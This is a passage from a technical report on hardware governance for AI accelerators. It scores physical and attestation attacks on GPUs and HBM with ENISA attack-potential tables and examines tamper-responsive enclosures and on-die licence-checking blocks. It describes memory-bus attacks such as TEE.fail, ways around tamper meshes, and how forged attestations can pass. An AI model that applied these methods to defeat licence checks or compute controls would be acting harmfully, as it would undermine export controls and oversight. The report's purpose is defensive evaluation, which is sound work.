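Nvidia's confidential computing feature protects a customer's data from the company that operates the server. It depends on a root of trust and attestations, as governance features would. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, count "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. The basic attacks involve devices placed on a connection outside the package, such as the link between the GPU and the main processor (CPU).

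In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) use a threat model that excludes opening the package to probe the HBM. They argue that the dense layers make this difficult and likely to damage the silicon permanently. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but they studied the H100's software and data transfers and did not try to open a package.

Nvidia's decisions about encryption mostly follow the same boundary:

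| Connection | Inside the package? | Encrypted in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to its HBM | Yes | No |
| B200 (Blackwell) to its HBM | Yes | Not stated |
| RTX PRO 6000 to its memory | No | Yes |
| GPU to CPU | No | Yes |
| Hopper GPU to Hopper GPU | No | No |
| Blackwell GPU to Blackwell GPU | No | Yes |

The RTX PRO 6000 is a Blackwell card with ordinary memory chips on its circuit board. NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that this card encrypts traffic to its memory, but the entry for the B200 has no such statement. NVIDIA therefore probably relies on the package to protect the B200's HBM. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack encrypts every bus, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack. Neither account specifies whether the protection includes the wires between the processor and its HBM.

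Encrypting the data on those wires looks feasible. 22 trillion bytes per second is about 1.4 trillion 16-byte AES blocks per second. A circuit that finished one block per cycle at Rubin's 2.38 GHz would handle 2.38 billion blocks per second, so the chip would need about 580 of them. At roughly a million transistors each, they would add less than 0.2% to Rubin's 336 billion. The extra power and the delay on every memory access would probably matter more to Nvidia than the area.

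An attacker who tapped the HBM would not get the chip's identity key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a signing key that is fused into the GPU at the factory and never exposed to software or firmware. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one security processor on the die can read it.

Licence checks and counters could be more exposed. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. An accelerator's firmware is also too large for the small memories inside a root of trust, so some of it probably runs from HBM. Someone who could change bits on the wires to the HBM might alter a licence check after the chip had verified its signature, without learning any key.

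On current chips, an attacker can falsify a GPU's usage counters without a physical attack. Monfared and colleagues note that software with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

### Three cheap attacks on server memory

Server memory usually comes on removable modules with contacts about 0.85 millimetres apart, more than 15 times the spacing of HBM contacts. In 2025, researchers showed three times that an attacker with access to the memory slots could defeat Intel's and AMD's memory encryption.

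| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | About $50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Memory slot and system software | Memory slot and system software | Memory slot and system software |
| Result | Read and changed protected data | Extracted an Intel attestation key | Extracted keys from Intel and AMD servers and got round GPU attestation |

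Intel (2025) acknowledged all three attacks but still does not count them among those its products are meant to resist. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires control of the operating system as well as physical access. An accelerator's owner would normally have both.

The effect on GPUs was indirect. A customer who rents a protected server gets one attestation from the CPU and another from the GPU. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) stole the key behind Intel's attestation and used it to forge the CPU's attestation. They then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying that attackers could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections", the protected environment the customer expected.

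The researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU or open its package. Their result shows that a valid attestation proves a genuine GPU answered somewhere, but not that this GPU is doing the work. A regulator would have the same problem if an owner kept one compliant accelerator to answer attestation requests on behalf of others. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point to a related weakness in Blackwell, whose memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protected environment, so an attack on the CPU can undermine them. In their draft standard for data centres that must resist the most capable states, they ask for accelerators that control their own isolation and have tamper-protected memory.

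TEE.fail also shows how quickly an estimate of difficulty can go out of date. Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for watching a memory bus cost about $170,000. TEE.fail's equipment costs less, which moves it from specialised to standard and takes 4 points off the attack's score. If the attack took an expert more than a month to develop and a proficient attacker could repeat it within a day, it would score 18, the same as the voltage attack on AMD's secure processor.

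Chuang and colleagues report that some users of protected servers now check that the hardware is in a trusted data centre. That works for a customer who can choose between cloud companies, but a location check on a smuggled accelerator relies on hardware that its owner may have opened. The team also recommends memory encryption that produces different output each time it encrypts the same data. Nvidia would need to follow that advice if it encrypted HBM, because the servers in all three attacks already had encrypted memory.

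### Scoring two ways into an accelerator

An attacker could tap the wires between the processor and its HBM, or attack the processor die through its back, for example with a laser. The estimates below use the same levels of time, skill and equipment for both attacks, so the totals differ only because of the package. They also assume that the TOE includes the package.

| Factor | HBM wires | Back of the processor die |
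|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Number of samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Package preparation | 2 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 |
| Phase subtotals | 15 + 16 | 13 + 12 |
| Total | 31 | 25 |
| Band | High | Moderate |
| Total if standard equipment is enough | 23 | 21 |
| Most generous total | 38 | 32 |

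In both cases, an expert with specialised equipment needs more than a month to develop the attack and up to a week to repeat it. The most generous totals allow for several experts spending more than four months on development, and for bespoke equipment both to develop the attack and to repeat it.

The HBM path gets the same high preparation level as the chip-on-chip package in ENISA's laser example, because the accelerator cannot do useful work without its memory. This brings the total to 31.

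That total could be too high, because ENISA tells evaluators to consider ways round the dependency between the chips, such as running the external memory at a lower frequency. If slower memory let an attacker use cheap, older measuring equipment, as Chuang's team did on servers, the equipment row would lose 4 points. If the repeat attack then needed no specialised equipment, the package could also lose its 4 exploitation points, bringing the total to 23. An evaluator might object that the second attacker still has to separate the chips by hand, and the certification body would have to decide.

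The other path may add no points for the package. ENISA lists packages with a grid of solder balls underneath as low effort when the attacker enters from the more accessible side, "typically back side for flip chip". An accelerator fits that description despite its size and price. Its HBM sits beside the processor rather than on top of it, so the lid is the main obstacle.

The rating comes from the lowest-scoring attack path, so it would be 25 points, the score for the back of the die, however hard the HBM wires are to reach.

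A developer could argue for the medium preparation level, because removing the lid from a large package that already tends to bend might destroy the chip. The medium level would raise the total to 28. The high level would be hard to justify for removing a lid, but it would raise the total to 31, so the chip's certificate could depend on how the laboratory classified this step.

An attack on the security processor's first code might succeed even on a package with ruined HBM, because that processor starts before the GPU is ready to calculate. Nvidia sells the H100 with five working stacks although the processor has connections for six, so a processor of this type can run with one stack missing. An evaluator would have to check how much the targeted function depends on the memory before giving the HBM any points.

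### Keeping an opened accelerator running

The preparation levels cover the risk of destroying a chip while opening it, but not whether the chip can afterwards go back into a server and run at full power for years, as unlicensed training would require.

Heat is the first difficulty. Blackwell's two dies have an area of about 16 square centimetres, so 1,000 watts works out at 62 watts per square centimetre, roughly eight times the figure for an electric hotplate. The silicon in the dies weighs about 3 grams and takes about 2 joules to warm by one degree Celsius. Without cooling, its temperature would rise at a rate of

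*P* / *C* = 1,000 / 2 = 500 degrees per second

where *P* is the power and *C* is the heat capacity. Some heat would spread into the rest of the package, but the chip would still have to shut down within a fraction of a second. The cold plate also presses on the surface that a laser has to reach. Failure-analysis laboratories can cool a working chip under a microscope with a transparent diamond window or a spray of liquid, but usually at far less than a kilowatt.

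An attacker can avoid much of this heat by using less power. Chu and colleagues note that users can set any lower power limit in software, and a chip draws much less as it starts up. At 50 watts, the same silicon would warm by 25 degrees per second, which a fan or a small cooler could handle. Heat therefore does little to protect a key from an attack at startup, but it is a much bigger obstacle to a modification that must stay in place during training.

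Bending is harder to avoid. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree, while the organic substrate expands by about 15. The difference over a length *L* is

Δ*L* = (15 − 3) × 10⁻⁶ × *L* × Δ*T*

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature. Common lead-free solder melts at about 220 degrees, so removing a package from its board means heating it by about 200 degrees. Over 50 millimetres, the substrate then grows by 0.12 millimetres more than the silicon, more than twice the spacing of the HBM contacts. Solder and resin hold the layers together, so much of this difference turns into bending and stress, which can crack a die or break a connection. Factories manage the stress with carefully controlled heating and with the lid and stiffener, but an attacker who has removed the lid has lost part of that support.

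A laboratory could test this by putting opened accelerators back under their coolers and running a training workload at full power for several weeks. If most of them failed, the developer would have good evidence that opened chips are hard to use without a license, even though an attacker might already have extracted their keys.

### The price of ruined samples

At $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell, the table's sample levels correspond to these sums:

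| Samples | Identification points | Exploitation points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | $270,000–360,000 |
| 29 | 1 | 2 | $870,000–1.16 million |
| 99 | 2 | 4 | $2.97–3.96 million |
| 500 | 3 | Not practical | $15–20 million |
| 2,000 | Not practical | Not practical | $60–80 million |

The last two rows assume mass production. NVIDIA describes plans for a Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, and two sites that size would reach the fixed limits.

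The cost of nine ruined Blackwells would stop most hobbyists and many university groups, but it adds nothing to the score. Buying only a few may also be difficult. Chu and colleagues report that most Blackwell GPUs go into racks of 72, whose GPUs alone would cost $2.2 million to $2.9 million. An owner who already has a rack can ruin a few chips without buying more, so this obstacle affects outside researchers more than the people governance features are meant to restrain.

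The limit of 2,000 samples may be too low for a government. Thiergart and colleagues plan for attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, and 2,000 Blackwells would use 6% to 8% of that. A government might accept the loss if it found an attack that worked on every accelerator of the same model. That attack would still rate High on the smartcard table.

For repeated attacks, the limit of 500 is far too generous. If an accelerator costs *c* and a fraction *p* of them survive opening, each working unlocked chip costs

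*c* / *p*

before labour and equipment. At $30,000 each and a 50% survival rate, that is $60,000. At 10%, it is $300,000, and the owner has destroyed nine accelerators to unlock one. Few owners would do this when they could instead sell the chips or use them within the terms of the licence. The table would add at most 2 exploitation points for using ten chips per success, and none if the losses came from preparing the package.

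An accelerator rating could replace the number of samples with the expected loss per unlocked chip, as a share of the chip's value. If the loss exceeded that value, an attacker who wants computing power would have no reason to repeat the attack. This test would not work for an attacker who wants a key shared by many chips, so the laboratory would still have to state what the attacker gains.

### What repair shops can already do

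Repair businesses offer a rough check on how rare the skills are. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's H100 and A100 accelerators, which the United States had barred from sale there. One company was repairing up to 500 a month. Repairs typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per GPU and included diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory and replacing broken parts.

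Chinese workshops have also moved the processors from RTX 4090 gaming cards to new circuit boards with twice the memory. They have to desolder a large processor package and solder it to the new board, and the finished card has to work well enough to sell. Many people can therefore handle an expensive GPU package without destroying it. This supports the low preparation level for reaching the back of a die, although the workshops do not normally work on the die itself.

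The repair reports are much weaker evidence about HBM. The 4090's memory chips sit outside its package, and their contacts are far enough apart for ordinary repair equipment. A company that fixes an H100's memory fault may have replaced a part on the board or changed a setting, and none of the reports shows a repairer separating HBM from a working processor and reconnecting it.

The trade in salvaged HBM suggests this is difficult. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that Chinese buyers were evading export controls by importing HBM in packages with a cheap processor die, then removing the memory. It believed the suppliers had used weak solder with a low melting point so that the stacks would come off easily. If that is right, the buyers needed packages designed for easy removal of the memory, which Nvidia's are not. They also wanted only the memory, so they could throw the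 processor away, while an attacker tapping the wires has to keep both parts working.

Repair shops could still make an attack cheaper. They handle accelerators that have failed beyond repair, and an attacker could practise removing lids and thinning dies on these for a fraction of the price of working chips. Someone with access to failed chips would need working samples only for the last steps, and so may spend less on ruined samples than estimated.

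A state could use packaging engineers instead of repairers. Chinese companies already assemble domestic AI processors with HBM, so their engineers know how to align the stacks, control bending and find broken connections. Taking apart a finished package is a different job, but they have much of the equipment and can practise on their own products first. An evaluator considering such a state as the attacker should be cautious about giving points for the rarity of package skills.

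## Tamper-detecting enclosures: from hardware security modules to accelerator boards

An accelerator's package does not respond when someone opens it. Banks and cloud companies keep their most valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), whose housing contains sensors that detect an intrusion and a circuit that then erases the keys. A similar housing around an accelerator could protect the whole board, including the memory wires and stop signals that a certified block on the die does not protect. European laboratories use a second points table to rate boxed products like these.

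### A second points table

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) is based on the Joint Interpretation Library's 2023 document of the same name, which has annexes for payment terminals, HSMs, tachographs and smart meters. Tachographs and smart meters have more in common with a governed accelerator than a bank card does. A tachograph records a lorry driver's hours and a smart meter records electricity use, so the holder of either device may want it to under-record. The European Commission had not yet made ENISA's version binding when ENISA published it.

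The guide divides attacks by scale. Macroscopic attacks target the whole device and its housing, micro attacks target circuit boards and the connections between chips, and nano attacks target the inside of a chip. Scale adds no points by itself, but it affects which tools an attacker needs and how long the work takes. An attack on an enclosed accelerator might involve all three scales, from cutting the housing to probing the die.

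| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to one day | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to one week | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Up to one month | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Multiple expert | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
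| | Restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| One sample | Non-functional | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy (under an hour of access) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
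| | Moderate (under a day) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Difficult (a week or more) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| | None | Not exploitable | Not exploitable | Not exploitable |

A total of 35 points counts as High, compared with 31 for smartcards. Moderate starts at 25, Enhanced-basic at 16 and Basic at 14.

The table assigns the same points for equipment as the smartcard table, but fewer for expertise and no extra points for time beyond one month. It counts working time, so a day is 8 hours and a month is 180 hours. Running a machine unattended for 24 hours counts as one working day.

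The evaluator assigns points to a sample according to its condition. A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware but can be used to study the housing. A functional sample runs the firmware without live keys, and a fully operational one is ready for use. If the attacker needs several samples of one kind, the evaluator multiplies the points by 1.5 for two samples, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten.

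ENISA gives the example of an attack that needs two non-functional and two functional samples, which scores 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.5 points. Four functional samples would also be enough and would score only 2 × 2 = 4 points, so the evaluator uses the lower figure.

Under this rule, ruining nine working accelerators would add 4 × 4 = 16 points for identification, whereas the smartcard table adds none. But an attacker could practise opening housings on broken units from a repair shop, and nine of those would add only 4 points.

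The window of opportunity reflects the risk that someone will notice the attack, so an attack that needs longer access earns more points. The levels don't cover access lasting between one day and one week, so the evaluator would have to decide how to score it. An attack by the accelerator's owner earns no points in this row because the owner has unlimited access, unless inspectors visit or the device has to report regularly to a server.

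The evaluator scores the whole attack path once. The path ends only when the attacker reaches something the product is meant to protect, so making a hole in the enclosure is not enough. An accelerator's security target would therefore have to list unlicensed computation as something to prevent. Otherwise, an owner who disabled the licence check without touching a key would not count as having completed an attack.

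### Scoring a way through the mesh

ENISA describes many attacks on enclosures but gives hints for rating them rather than actual scores. For example, a hairdryer may be enough to lift an ordinary seal, while a specialised one is hard to remove without leaving a trace. The scores below are therefore illustrative, not official.

Suppose an expert spends up to a month learning to get through an enclosure's protective mesh and reach a key. The expert ruins four non-functional units, tests the method on one fully operational unit, and uses specialised machine tools. A second expert then needs a full working week to repeat the attack on another unit.

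| Factor | Box table, guarded site | Box table, owner's device | Smartcard table, owner's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 6 + 4 | 6 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 + 5 | 0 + 0 | No such row |
| Phase subtotals | 14 + 19 | 14 + 14 | 11 + 12 |
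| Total | 33 | 28 | 23 |
| Band | Moderate | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |

The guarded site adds 5 points because the second attacker needs a week of unnoticed access. The first attacker can work on a purchased unit elsewhere, so the guards make no difference to identification.

None of these totals reaches High, but all three would if the evaluator decided that machining the housing and working on the circuits required experts in different fields and clearly different test benches. That decision would add 10 points to each of the two box totals and 8 to the smartcard total.

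### How an enclosure detects an intruder

A tamper mesh is a long, thin conductor that runs back and forth across the inside of the housing or through the resin around the board. A monitoring circuit measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Cutting the conductor raises the resistance, and bridging part of it lowers the resistance.

Heat makes tampering harder to recognise from changes in the mesh's resistance. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming the mesh by 20 degrees raises its resistance by about 8%. An attacker who bridges 3% of the mesh changes the resistance by less than that. To correct for temperature, designers can compare two conductors that lie side by side and warm up together. However, an accelerator heats its surroundings unevenly and its power changes suddenly, so the two conductors may not stay at the same temperature.

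According to ENISA, a mesh is harder to get past if its conductor is chemically similar to the surrounding resin, because a solvent that removes the resin also destroys the conductor. The connector between the mesh and the board can be a weak point.

Other sensors are meant to detect attacks that might leave the mesh intact. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, voltage disturbances, lasers, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Cold is a concern because ordinary memory loses its contents more slowly when chilled, so a key might survive for a while after the circuit cuts the power.

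The sensors have to work during shipping and storage, so the enclosure usually needs a battery. The battery often also powers the memory that holds the master key, in which case removing the battery erases the key. A 1 ampere-hour battery could supply 10 microamperes for about 11 years, but many sensors would drain it faster. An attacker may target the battery or the monitoring processor, but has to disable the tamper response before it finishes erasing the key.

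O'Gara and colleagues suggest using two layers of batteries. Removing a large outer battery would start a delay long enough for maintenance, after which a small inner battery would trigger the tamper response. Technicians could then replace the outer battery, which is the part most likely to run out, without opening the secure area.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) could protect the key without a battery. Manufacturing differences give each enclosure slightly different electrical properties, from which the device derives its key every time it starts. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose that the same circuit switch to active monitoring once it has derived the key.

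A device can also detect tampering by sending radio waves around the inside of its enclosure and checking whether the reflections change. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that researchers had tested one prototype only against metal probes.

### What a FIPS 140-3 level measures

American buyers often judge HSMs by FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for products that perform cryptography. Its four levels have these main physical requirements:

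| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque housing or coating that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong housing that erases unprotected keys if someone opens a removable cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases unprotected keys |

The upper two levels also address abnormal voltages and temperatures.

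A FIPS level shows that a product has certain defences and passed set tests, whereas an attack-potential score estimates the effort needed for the easiest attack the laboratory found. Two Level 3 products could therefore differ greatly in how long they resist someone who cuts through a wall instead of opening the cover. A FIPS level also does not separate the effort of working out an attack from the effort of repeating it.

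Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so the lack of public attacks may be partly because few outsiders have tried.

Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. Unlike a FIPS level, exploitation points would give a rough indication of that cost.

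### Ten laboratories test an encrypted drive

Evaluating a boxed product takes both software and hardware skills, but many laboratories specialise in one or the other. In 2019, the French agency ANSSI gave ten laboratories the same product to test and assigned many of them work outside their usual field. *Inter-CESTI*, a joint account by ANSSI and the laboratories, describes the results.

The product was WooKey, an open-source USB drive that encrypts its contents. It has a touch screen, and the user unlocks it with two PINs and a removable smartcard. Each laboratory received an open device with a working debugging port, along with three smartcards the laboratory could reprogram. It also received a closed device with a locked port, two locked smartcards, and a security target listing what WooKey was meant to protect.

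ANSSI excluded lasers, focused ion beams and other methods that require opening a chip, because those attacks would score too high for the French certification scheme it had in mind. It allowed voltage attacks with equipment costing a few hundred euros. The trial therefore tested the electronics and software more than the strength of the housing.

*Inter-CESTI* presents 15 analyses:

| Result | Number |
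|---|---|
| A weakness with a direct fix | 3 |
| A fault attack that the microcontroller makes hard to prevent | 4 |
| Advice on improving the code, but no practical attack | 3 |
| No concrete way to exploit the product | 3 |
| Possible leakage from the touch screen, still under study | 2 |

One of the weaknesses was in the exchange between the drive and its smartcard. An attacker who entered a wrong PIN and recorded the exchange could calculate a secret stored on the card and then guess the first PIN by brute force. The smartcard's chip was certified, but its certificate did not cover WooKey's own protocol.

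Another attack used a voltage disturbance to trigger an error in the code that communicates with the smartcard. A team that tested only software or only hardware might have missed it. An accelerator evaluation would need people who can test both, because the owner controls the software as well as the power supply.

The trial is not a good measure of how closely laboratories agree on a score, because ANSSI gave them mostly different tests. But several independently examined WooKey's small startup program, some with voltage or electromagnetic faults and others with mathematical analysis of the code. They found weaknesses in it by different methods, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on one unusually skilled team.

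The review of the smartcard programs took around 20 person-days for about 3,200 lines of code, or 160 lines a day. At that rate, one reviewer would need about 28 years to review a million lines of accelerator firmware. A small, separate program for licence checks would be much more practical to review.

### An enclosure around the whole accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip, all its memory and a monitoring processor in one tamper-responsive enclosure, a design it calls a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The monitoring processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could check or block work and encrypt outgoing data. The tamper-detection circuit would be separate from the monitoring processor so that nobody could trigger a tamper response remotely.

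This design addresses the main limitation of certifying only a block on the die, because the connections between the licence check, the memory and the computing circuits would all be inside the protected area. However, wires on a circuit board are much easier to reach than wires inside a die, so an owner who got through the enclosure might find the rest of the attack easy. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the monitoring processor itself to resist voltage glitches, and suggest placing it close to fragile parts or tamper sensors.

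### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

Petrie and Aarne consider chips that produce up to 1,200 watts of heat. One option is to run the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across such a layer is

Δ*T* = *P* × *t* / (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the power, *t* is the thickness, *k* is the thermal conductivity and *A* is the area. A plastic film with a built-in mesh might be 0.1 millimetres thick and have a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree. Over the 16 square centimetres of Blackwell's two dies, the difference would be

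1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.3 × 0.0016) = 250 degrees

That would destroy the chip. A silicon or ceramic layer with a thermal conductivity of 150 W/(m·K) would reduce the temperature difference to half a degree, so the layer is feasible in the right material. Its contact with the chip and cooler would add some thermal resistance, and Rubin's 2,300 watts would nearly double these temperature differences.

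The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and carry the heat out through the wall. Removing 1,200 watts with coolant that warms by 10 degrees takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute, or about 6,000 litres of air. Air cooling therefore needs large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio waves to check that its shape has not changed. ENISA warns about a similar problem in tachographs with printers, where the paper drawer can leave an opening big enough for tools.

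Liquid cooling needs only narrow pipes. The liquid could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside, so that no pipe would cross the boundary. This is probably the easiest arrangement to protect, and many new accelerator racks already use liquid cooling. But a closed loop needs a pump, which nobody could repair without opening the enclosure.

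### False alarms and repairs

A bank can keep a spare HSM in case a false alarm makes one erase its keys, but a large training cluster has far more devices that could fail this way. For a cluster of 100,000 enclosures to average no more than one false alarm a month, each enclosure would have to average at least 8,300 years between false alarms.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a network in which any sensor can trigger the tamper response, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one part. If false alarms are independent, ten sensors would produce about ten times as many false alarms as one. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also let an attacker succeed by avoiding all but one sensor.

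Broken accelerators are a separate problem, because opening an enclosure to repair them gives people a chance to tamper with it. Enclosures with more accelerators are more likely to need repairs. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, an enclosure with one accelerator has a 5% chance of a failure in its first year, while a sealed rack of 72 has a 98% chance.

The builder could seal spare accelerators inside the enclosure. At the same failure rate, a rack would need to start with about 89 accelerators to have an average of 72 still working after four years. The 17 spares would cost at least $510,000 at Blackwell prices. Petrie and Aarne note that spares are easier to use in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

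A rack-sized enclosure would be quicker to design because it could fit around existing equipment. But one successful attack would give access to every accelerator inside, and the enclosure's larger surface would leave more room for flaws. An enclosure around one board would take more engineering, but an owner would have to repeat the attack for every accelerator.

### Evidence or response?

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone opened it. It needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and it may be enough when inspectors can visit and the owner fears being caught. Inspectors do not have to check every unit. If an owner has tampered with 1% of a large cluster's enclosures and inspection always reveals tampering, checking 300 random units gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with.

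That figure depends heavily on the quality of the seal. If the owner can repair seals well enough to fool inspectors nine times out of ten, the inspectors would have to check about 3,000 units for the same 95% chance. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Cameras would make it harder still.

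Tamper evidence does little against a smuggler, because no inspector will see the broken seal. A server could detect that a device had stopped reporting and reject its key, but the chip could still do calculations. The enclosure's response to tampering would therefore have to disable the accelerator as well as erase its secrets.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts. A manufacturer could add these to existing designs.
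- The chip could contain many one-time switches that must stay in a certain pattern for it to work, and the response would change them permanently. This requires a new chip design.
- A thin layer of heat-producing material could destroy part of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

With all three, a false alarm means losing an accelerator instead of a key. As with fault detectors, designers could reserve the permanent response for clear evidence of a breach and erase only the keys after a doubtful reading. A laboratory would then have to test the thresholds as well as the sensors.

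O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on the kind of high-performance chips used for AI training. They suggest starting with programmable chips if chip makers will not cooperate.

### Protecting model weights in a guarded building

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 would apply tamper protection to accelerators that handle a developer's most sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection to cover every place where confidential data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory, not just the root of trust. Chip makers would also have to use anti-tamper measures throughout design, manufacturing and assembly.

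The operator would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It would also check a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they reject unsigned code and produce valid attestations.

The draft sets no minimum attack score for an accelerator's tamper protection and leaves the choice of mechanisms to a risk assessment. It requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3 only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Its open questions include whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for the planned deployment in 2028 or 2029.

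SL5 is meant to protect the owner from spies and disloyal staff. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the secure area, so an intruder would struggle to get a week alone with an accelerator, much as at the guarded site in the scoring example. Governance hardware has to resist the owner, who can work on it undisturbed for as long as necessary, so an enclosure strong enough for SL5 may be too weak for an export licence.

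### Choosing a guide for an accelerator board

The security-box guide suits an enclosed accelerator board better than the smartcard guide. It deals directly with housings, meshes, batteries and connections between chips, and evaluators can account for inspections through its "window of opportunity" factor. It also covers products like tachographs, whose users may want to falsify a count.

The table would still need changes. In the scoring example, 8 of the 28 points for the owner's attack come from using one fully operational unit in each phase. Those points make sense for an HSM with live banking keys, which is hard to obtain, but an accelerator's owner already has working units. Without those 8 points, the total falls to 20, which is only Enhanced-basic. The table should also distinguish an attack that takes five weeks from one that takes a year, as the smartcard table does.

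The smartcard table remains the better choice for testing the root of trust on its own, with the enclosure already open. That test is necessary because the two layers' scores cannot simply be added together. Suppose the owner's 20-point attack on the enclosure exposes a chip that a cheap voltage glitch can defeat. The attacker is already an expert with specialised tools, so the glitch adds no points for skill or equipment. If the extra time moved both phases up to the next time level, the total would rise by only 3 points, to 23.

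## Licence-checking circuits spread across an accelerator die

A designer could build thousands of small barriers into the chip instead of putting a single enclosure around the whole board. James Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering tiny circuits called security blocks across an accelerator. Each block checks its own signed licence and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the chip.

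Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), puts the licence check in firmware. After a secure boot, the chip checks its memory for an unused licence and counts down an allowance as it runs. This design would be quicker to deploy because it uses existing security hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some chip functions, as a commercial precedent. But a firmware check is a single target that one well-timed fault might defeat.

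### How a block works

Each block is a deadman's switch, which stops the logic it controls unless someone has recently authorised it to continue. Petrie chose this design because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, the challenge, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
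2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that challenge.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its wiring, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance drops by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops its logic.

The logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a data packet left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If enough of these switches stopped, the chip's results would be useless.

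An old licence is worthless because each challenge is new. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences a day for five years. That would be about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance of a new challenge matching any earlier one would be

3.65 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the block needs no battery or clock and stores no record that an owner could roll back. But a chip that restarts during a network failure stays locked, even if its last licence was meant to cover several more days. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for emergencies, but a data centre might need them immediately after a power cut.

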